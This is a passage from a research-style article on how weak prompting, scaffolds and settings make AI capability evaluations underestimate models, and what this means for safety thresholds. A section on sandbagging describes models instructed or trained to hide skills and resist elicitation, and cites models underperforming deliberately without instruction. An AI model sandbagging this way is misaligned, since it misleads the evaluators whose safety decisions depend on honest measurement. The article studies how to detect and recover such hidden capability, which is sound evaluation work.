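| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 284 billion | 38.1 | close to 0 |

The first three models are practically tied with an exemplar but up to 26 points apart without one, and DeepSeek's model solves almost nothing without it. Decoding also differed between the two conditions, because the Alice AI Team used greedy decoding with the exemplar and random sampling without it. Still, neither column alone would rank the models' abilities fairly. Yandex's model had a final training stage devoted to reasoning and tool use, which may be why it did better without an exemplar. Base models and reasoning models have become harder to distinguish as developers add such material before instruction tuning.

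Unsuitable exemplars can hide a base model's ability. *Limite 1B* (2026) reports that a small base model scored 60.7 percent on 500 competition problems from MATH, and 73.4 percent when the prompt ended with a marker that opens a section of reasoning. On the easier, grade-school problems of GSM8K, the same marker lowered its score from 80.5 to 46.1 percent. The developers used exemplars in the style of MATH for both tests and suspect that these suit GSM8K poorly. They report no run with better-matched exemplars, but a model that can solve most of the MATH problems should be able to solve more than half of those in GSM8K.

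A base model may need only a short cue, far less than an exemplar, to reason better. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tests cues such as "To determine", which the model has to continue. In one comparison on AIME 2024, a cue raised the share of questions answered correctly in a single attempt from 12.0 to 23.3 percent. The share answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts rose only from 51.9 to 56.6 percent. The model could already reach most of these answers occasionally without the cue, which mainly made it do so more often.

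Small models with little training can also depend on exemplars after instruction tuning, though not equally for every kind of problem. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, trained a Tamil and English model with 2.5 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, which is very little by current standards. In an informal comparison, its chat version had failed every multi-step reasoning problem. Before training it further, they used 40 questions to test whether a prompt alone could produce correct answers. The model got 14 right when answering directly and 17 with three worked examples. They had decided in advance to count only a statistically significant gain of at least 6, so the result was negative.

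The total combines a rise from 3 to 11 correct answers on the 12 arithmetic word problems with a fall from 11 to 6 on the other 28 questions. Kumaresan and colleagues had not planned this breakdown, and with so few questions the fall could easily be chance. The rise in arithmetic is harder to dismiss. With direct prompting, the model solved 25 percent of the arithmetic problems, although it was capable of solving more than 90 percent. The worked examples did not improve its results in logic, ordering or number sequences.

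## Under-elicitation in capability evaluations

A capability evaluation is meant to establish what a model can do. Unless the model guessed or the answers leaked, a high score shows that it can do the task under at least one set-up, but a low score can be due to either the model or the test. For the same reason, when Wei and colleagues tried to make a model reverse a list, one prompt that worked was stronger evidence than two that failed.

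People most want to reach a negative conclusion from a safety test, such as that a model can't help anyone build a weapon, but no single failure establishes that. A tester can only show that the model failed under a range of set-ups and argue that it would have failed under others too.

To make this precise, let a set-up $u$ include everything a tester may change to help the model: exemplars, instructions, decoding, tools and the number of attempts. Each set-up has a cost in money, computing time or labour. A model's reachable capability within a budget $B$ is the highest accuracy that any affordable set-up gives:

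$$C_B(M)=\max_{u:\,\mathrm{cost}(u)\le B}\mathrm{acc}(M,u,s)$$

The elicitation gap of the set-up $u_0$ that the tester actually used is the shortfall from that maximum:

$$g_B(u_0)=C_B(M)-\mathrm{acc}(M,u_0,s)$$

The scoring rule $s$ stays fixed, because a tester who could change it could reach 100 percent by marking every answer correct. It must accept a correct answer in any format, unlike the rules that missed boxed answers on GSM8K.

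Nobody can compute a model's maximum score under a given elicitation budget, because the maximum ranges over every possible prompt. But the score from any set-up within the budget is a lower bound on it, apart from statistical noise, and a larger budget can't lower the maximum. The definition needs a budget because evaluators often count fine-tuning as elicitation, although the model is then no longer frozen, and unlimited training could teach a model almost anything.

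### One model on both sides of a threshold

The scores of text-davinci-002 on GSM8K show how large the gap can be. The last column compares each score with the highest in the table.

| Set-up | Answer taken from | Score (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | one reply | 12.5 | 60.7 |
| Eight exemplars without rationales | one reply | 15.6 | 57.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | one reply | 40.7 | 32.5 |
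| Eight exemplars with rationales | one reply | 46.9 | 26.3 |
| Eight exemplars with rationales | a vote | 58.2 | 15.0 |
| Random questions, newly annotated | a vote | 63.9 | 9.3 |
| Uncertain questions, newly annotated | a vote | 73.2 | 0 |

If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that solves half of these problems, the choice of set-up alone would have decided whether the safeguards applied. The model scored below that threshold in four of the set-ups and above it in three.

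With 1,319 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval around 46.9 runs from about 44.2 to 49.6. This excludes the threshold of 50, so even a careful tester could have reported with confidence that the model was below it. The developer could not have detected under-elicitation from the interval, because it accounts for chance in which questions the test contains but not for the choice of prompt.

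These scores come from several papers, so small differences between rows mean little. Diao and colleagues copied the 58.2 from earlier work, and Codex chose the questions behind the 73.2. But the overall pattern doesn't depend on any one of these results. Fu and colleagues' long exemplars scored 55.4 percent with one reply per question and 71.5 percent with an ordinary vote. A tester could therefore have crossed the threshold without voting, and come close to the top score without using Codex to choose questions.

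The model did not change, but its best published score rose because researchers kept finding better ways to use it. A developer who tested it in 2022 could not have tried methods that appeared in 2023. If people will keep using a model, its safety evaluation has to allow for later discoveries like these.

### Tools, scaffolds and computing time

Current models reason without exemplars, and switching to a different set of eight examples seldom changes their scores as much as it did for earlier models. Much of what they can do depends on the scaffold, the program that lets a model search the web, run code, read files and act on the results.

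In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) measured this on 139 questions from the two easier levels of GAIA, which tests general-assistant tasks that need browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Five models tried each question three times under each of three scaffolds. ReAct alternates between thinking and acting in a single loop. Planner-Actor-Rater has one role break up the task, another carry out the parts and a third review progress. The last scaffold has the model write a complete plan without using tools, then execute it.

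On the harder of the two levels, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 20 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14 for Claude Opus 4.7, 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6 for GPT-5.5. Starace's headline figure of 28 points is for Opus and excludes runs affected by a software fault, which mostly hit the two more elaborate scaffolds. The 14-point figure counts those runs as wrong answers. Excluding them amounts to assuming that they would have gone as well as the others. If the fault struck more often on long, difficult tasks, the true gap is between the two figures.

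The smaller gaps may be due to chance. Starace treats GPT-5.5 as a borderline case because the confidence interval for its gap narrowly excludes zero. But the gap is the difference between the best and worst of three scores, which can never be negative, so its interval excludes zero almost automatically. On 86 questions, three equally good scaffolds would usually differ by a few points.

Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold. Among the Anthropic models, the opposite happened at the harder level once the faulty runs were excluded, with Opus gaining the most from the elaborate scaffolds. No scaffold was best throughout, so a tester who used only one would have underestimated some models more than others.

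ReAct had a somewhat different set of tools, so its scores reflect the tools as well as the loop. Starace also switched off reasoning in every model to control costs, so even the best scores in this comparison are probably below what the models can reach. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan may partly replace the missing reasoning, much as exemplars seem to have made up for a poor set-up in Ge and colleagues' tests of distilled models.

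Pimpale and colleagues (2025) report a larger gap in a forecasting paper that Starace cites. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33 percent with low elicitation and 62.2 percent with high elicitation on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software projects.

Scaffolds seem to matter less when a question needs no tools. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) scored 60,112 replies from six models on tests of bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Averaged over the models, ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold each changed the score by less than a point. A third scaffold, which split each question among several calls, lowered it by 7.3 points, and most of those calls omitted the answer options. Asking the same questions in open form instead of multiple choice changed scores by about 5 to 20 points, although the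 scoring method also changed.

Opposite effects on individual models partly average out. On the sycophancy questions, the scaffold that split up the task lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. These tests also measure behavior more than ability, so they are only indirect evidence about capability.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Starace, METR's paper on the method treats the published horizons as reasonable lower bounds, because proper elicitation can make a very large difference. However, when METR (2026) expanded its task set by 34 percent and changed its evaluation software, the software accounted for a relatively small share of the shift in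 the estimates, which came mainly from the task changes and random noise.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a set-up that halves a model's measured horizon makes it look like a model from about 3.6 months earlier. Thorough elicitation is also becoming expensive, because the horizons of public models now reach up to 27 hours of skilled human work and testing each additional scaffold means running such long tasks again.

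### Published results lag behind the models

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, describe a related problem for readers of the research literature, which they call the publication elicitation gap. They collected 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and compared the models in them with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. They measured the models with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number (150 for GPT-5).

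The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, which is more than the 7.9 points that separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. But most papers don't state when testing took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date. Among the 746 papers that state the date and whose models have an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Either the estimated dates inflate the 10.45-point figure or researchers who report their testing dates also tend to use newer models.

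Most of this compares different models, so it is not an elicitation gap as defined above. Gringras and Salahshoor distinguish papers that test an old model, papers that test a cheaper model when a better one from the same family exists, and papers that leave out the settings. Only the settings concern elicitation, and papers document them poorly. About 21.2 percent of full-text articles on reasoning models disclose whether reasoning was on or off, and just 2.2 percent of abstracts do.

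They warn that such shortcomings multiply. If each of nine shortcomings preserves 90 percent of a model's performance, together they leave 39 percent. This calculation assumes that the losses are independent, which is doubtful, since more reasoning can make up for a missing scaffold. Several steps in their worked example also swap in a weaker model, so the example does not isolate the effect of the set-up.

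An estimated 52.5 percent of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Someone who reads that AI fails at clinical diagnosis may not learn that the researchers tested GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any evaluations, and they do not claim that a better model or setup would have reversed the findings.

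### Models that hide a known skill

An elicitation gap is hard to measure because the model's true maximum performance is unknown. Researchers can avoid this problem by taking a model with a known skill, making it perform badly, and testing which methods recover the skill.

Greenblatt (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, used models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often fully recovered the hidden abilities without the password. It could also recover abilities that the demonstrations did not cover, including some locked with a different password. Greenblatt warns that the method may be unreliable when good demonstrations are unavailable, for example because the model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people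 who would write them.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, included few-shot prompts in a similar comparison. They instructed four open models to answer questions wrongly, then tried to recover the right answers. In one condition they added five correctly answered examples to the prompt, and in another they fine-tuned the model on four. The fine-tuning scores here come from LoRA, which trains a small number of additional weights. On MMLU, the scores in percent were:

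| Model | Told to underperform | With five exemplars | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 24 billion weights | 24.3 | 15.6 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 27.3 | 73.0 | 57.1 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 47.3 | 51.3 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 16.5 | 20.0 | 74.5 |

Exemplars recovered a lot of performance from Qwen3, little from GPT-OSS and Llama, and none from Mistral, whose score fell. Fine-tuning raised all four scores, although the results for Qwen3 and Llama varied between runs, with standard deviations of 11 and 12 points. Four examples can't teach a model the material in a test covering dozens of academic subjects, so these gains must come from knowledge the models already had.

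A score well below chance can be evidence that a model usually recognizes the right answer, because it could not otherwise avoid that answer so consistently. On ARC-Challenge, where guessing among four options gives about 25 percent, Mistral scored 16.5 percent when instructed to underperform and 6.4 percent when five exemplars were added. Unreadable replies would also produce a score below chance, so a tester has to read some of the replies before drawing that conclusion.

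Results differed for Mistral models trained to underperform. Two password-locked models scored 57.8 and 51.4 percent with five exemplars, compared with 39.2 and 21.5 percent after LoRA fine-tuning. Two others, trained further to resist elicitation, scored only 26.8 and 28.1 percent with exemplars. For one of these, starting the model's reply with a phrase that committed it to the correct answer gave 60.8 percent. A tester who used only one of these methods would have missed a hidden skill that another method recovered.

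Niyigaba and colleagues also proposed their own method, which switches off attention heads whose activity becomes less coordinated with that of related heads when the model underperforms. Combined with five exemplars, this raised Llama's MMLU score from 20.0 to 47.1 percent. With the heads switched off, Mistral scored 53.0 percent without exemplars but only 19.4 percent with them, so the exemplars undid most of the recovery.

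Niyigaba and colleagues call strategic underperformance sandbagging, and distinguish it from ordinary failure and from refusing a request on safety grounds. It also differs from under-elicitation, in which the tester's prompt is too weak but nothing in the model would counteract a better one. All of these can produce the same low score, but they need different responses. Clearer instructions, tools or more attempts should help an under-elicited model. A tester can identify most refusals by reading the replies. A sandbagging model may keep failing under every prompt, so researchers turn to fine-tuning and study the model's internal activity.

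The models in these experiments underperformed because researchers had told or trained them to. Niyigaba and colleagues also cite work by Meinke and colleagues (2024) in which models deliberately underperformed in controlled settings without explicit instructions to do so. These findings don't imply that sandbagging explains ordinary low scores, since missing rationales, short exemplars and unreadable answers account for large gaps on GSM8K without it.

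### What developers commit to

A finding that a model lacks a capability matters because safety policies rely on it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind defines capability levels at which serious misuse could occur and links them to scores on measurable tasks. If a model stays below these levels, the company can make an inability argument, which holds that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm and so needs no safeguards against it.

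Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their own failure to cause harm with a model is weak evidence that it is safe, since "a bad actor may put in much more effort than we do". When they test safeguards, they compensate by giving the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them. By the same reasoning, the budget $B$ in a capability test should be at least what a determined attacker could spend.

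In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' policies, including Google DeepMind's, against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score only 39 percent on risk analysis and evaluation, the part that covers thresholds. The assessment covers written commitments, so a company may do more or less in practice than its score suggests.

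Many of the commitments leave room for discretion, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". A weak elicitation requirement also gives developers discretion over how they test, even when the threshold is exact. In the GSM8K example, a developer could have met the literal terms of a commitment about a 50 percent threshold by testing with eight exemplars and one reply per question.

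These policies are beginning to have legal consequences. Stelling and colleagues write that companies can comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a safety framework, and that California's SB-53 provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. They argue that thresholds should include a safety margin and that companies should update their safeguards when scaffolds improve, even if the model stays the same. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, the UK AI Security Institute treats individual benchmark results as snapshots in time.

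### When to stop looking

A score that no longer rises with further effort is a good reason to stop only if the attempts have differed in kind. A tester who kept adding answer-only exemplars for text-davinci-002 would probably have seen its GSM8K score level off far below what the model could reach with a one-sentence instruction.

A simple model shows how much repeated failure proves. Suppose a tester initially gives even odds that a model has some ability, and that each serious attempt would bring the ability out with probability $q$ if it is there. After $n$ independent failures, the probability that the model has it is

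$$\frac{(1-q)^n}{1+(1-q)^n}$$

Suppose a model is as likely to have a capability as to lack it. Suppose also that, if it has the capability, each independent attempt to elicit it has a one in three chance of success, since one of three writers succeeded with the reversed list. The probability that the model has the capability is then 31 percent after two failures and less than 2 percent after ten. Real attempts are rarely independent, because testers share ideas and reuse each other's prompts, so repeated failures are weaker evidence than this calculation implies. Sandbagging would weaken the evidence further, because it could make all ten attempts fail.

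A team can estimate $q$ by applying its usual methods to several models with a deliberately hidden skill and counting how often it recovers the skill. If it can't recover skills it knows are there, it has little reason to trust its failure to find others. Five exemplars appear to be a poor test for deliberate underperformance, because in Niyigaba and colleagues' MMLU results they raised the score by more than 5 points on only one model in four.

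How much effort to put into elicitation also depends on how far the best score is from the threshold. If the best score is 20 percent and the threshold is 50, a false negative would mean the tester had missed at least 30 points, about as much as the largest gaps on GAIA and SWE-bench Verified. That is less likely than missing a few points, but still possible, since text-davinci-002 gained 58 points over its score with answer-only exemplars. If the best score is 46.9 percent, a gain of just over 3 points would change the decision, so it is sensible to keep searching or to act as if the model had crossed the threshold.

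### Scores that are too high

Searching hard for a high score risks overstating a model's ability, because exemplars can supply part of what the test is supposed to measure, as they did in O'Brien and colleagues' altered arithmetic. A stronger model that breaks down the questions can do the same, as GPT-4 did for Sevinc and Gumus.

Whether exemplars are legitimate help in a capability evaluation depends on who could write them. If an expert writes out a method for a dangerous task and the model then applies it, the test shows what that expert and the model can do together. This is relevant if the worry is that experts will work faster, but it provides little evidence of what a novice could do with the model alone. A handwritten coin-flip exemplar is less of a problem because almost anyone could have written it.

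A tester who tunes prompts on the test questions and reports the best score will overstate the model's capability, because that score is partly luck. Retesting the chosen prompt on new questions corrects for this, but not for a scoring rule that accepts inadequate work. METR found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent AI agents' solutions that pass the automatic checks in SWE-bench Verified. The scores can therefore overstate the present value of the agents' work. This doesn't show that the models are incapable of better, since METR notes that more elicitation or human feedback might make the agents more useful.

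Evaluators comparing models must decide what to hold equal. Giving each model the same prompt and scaffold is simple, but it favours whichever model the set-up suits, as with the base models in the Alice AI Team's programming test. Evaluators can instead give each model the same budget and compare the best results. This is closer to a comparison of reachable capabilities, but it depends on the testers trying equally hard. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models and less on the others, so some of its lower bounds are probably tighter than others.

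Unequal elicitation effort does not necessarily change how models rank. Starace cites Ndzomga (2026), who tested 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations and found that the models' order stayed stable even when changing the scaffold made their scores hard to predict. But a safety threshold depends on the score itself, so a stable ranking is little help in applying one.

A peak score is also a poor measure of reliability. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues collected 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four closely related questions. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 percent right in a single attempt. When models had to succeed consistently across a family, the average fell to 85.8 percent. Among all 18 models, the difference between succeeding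 at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

For the best models, this drop is about what occasional random mistakes would produce. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 89 percent of the time. More computation does not remove all the errors. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

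Whether a model's average success rate or its chance of succeeding at least once matters more depends on how the model is used. Someone who relies on it for routine work needs it to succeed every time, but an attacker who can recognise a success may need only one. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts, so a low average score offers little reassurance against such an attacker. But counting a question as solved after any success makes sense only if guessing is unlikely to work. On a question with four options, random guessing finds the right one at least once in 16 attempts 99 percent of the time.

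### What an evaluation report should state

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for describing the configuration that researchers tested, and they want journals to enforce it and funders to make grants depend on it. For a test meant to support a claim about what a model can or cannot do, the evidence on exemplars and scaffolds suggests stating at least the following:

- The exact model version and the date of testing. In Diao and colleagues' experiments, the March 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo scored 64.4 percent on StrategyQA with ordinary chain-of-thought exemplars, and the June version scored 80.5.
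- The complete prompt, including the exemplars and their order, who wrote them, and whether their questions came from the test.
- The tools, scaffold and decoding settings, whether reasoning was on, the limit on its length, and how many replies the model gave to each question.
- The scoring rule, with the share of replies it could not read and the share that were refusals.
- Every set-up the testers tried, with its score, and the money, computing time and labour they spent. If they picked the best one, they should add its score on new questions.
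- Average accuracy, the share of questions solved at least once, and the share solved every time, with the number of attempts behind each figure.
- Any fine-tuning, and whether the same methods recovered a known skill from a model trained to hide it.

Evaluators should conclude only what this record supports. For text-davinci-002, they could have correctly reported that the model solved 46.9 percent of GSM8K with eight handwritten exemplars and one reply per question, and readers would have seen what remained to be tried. It would have been false to say that the model cannot solve half of GSM8K. Evaluators who argue that a model lacks a capability should also state the budget they considered, explain why an attacker is unlikely to exceed it, and specify how large an elicitation gap would overturn their conclusion.
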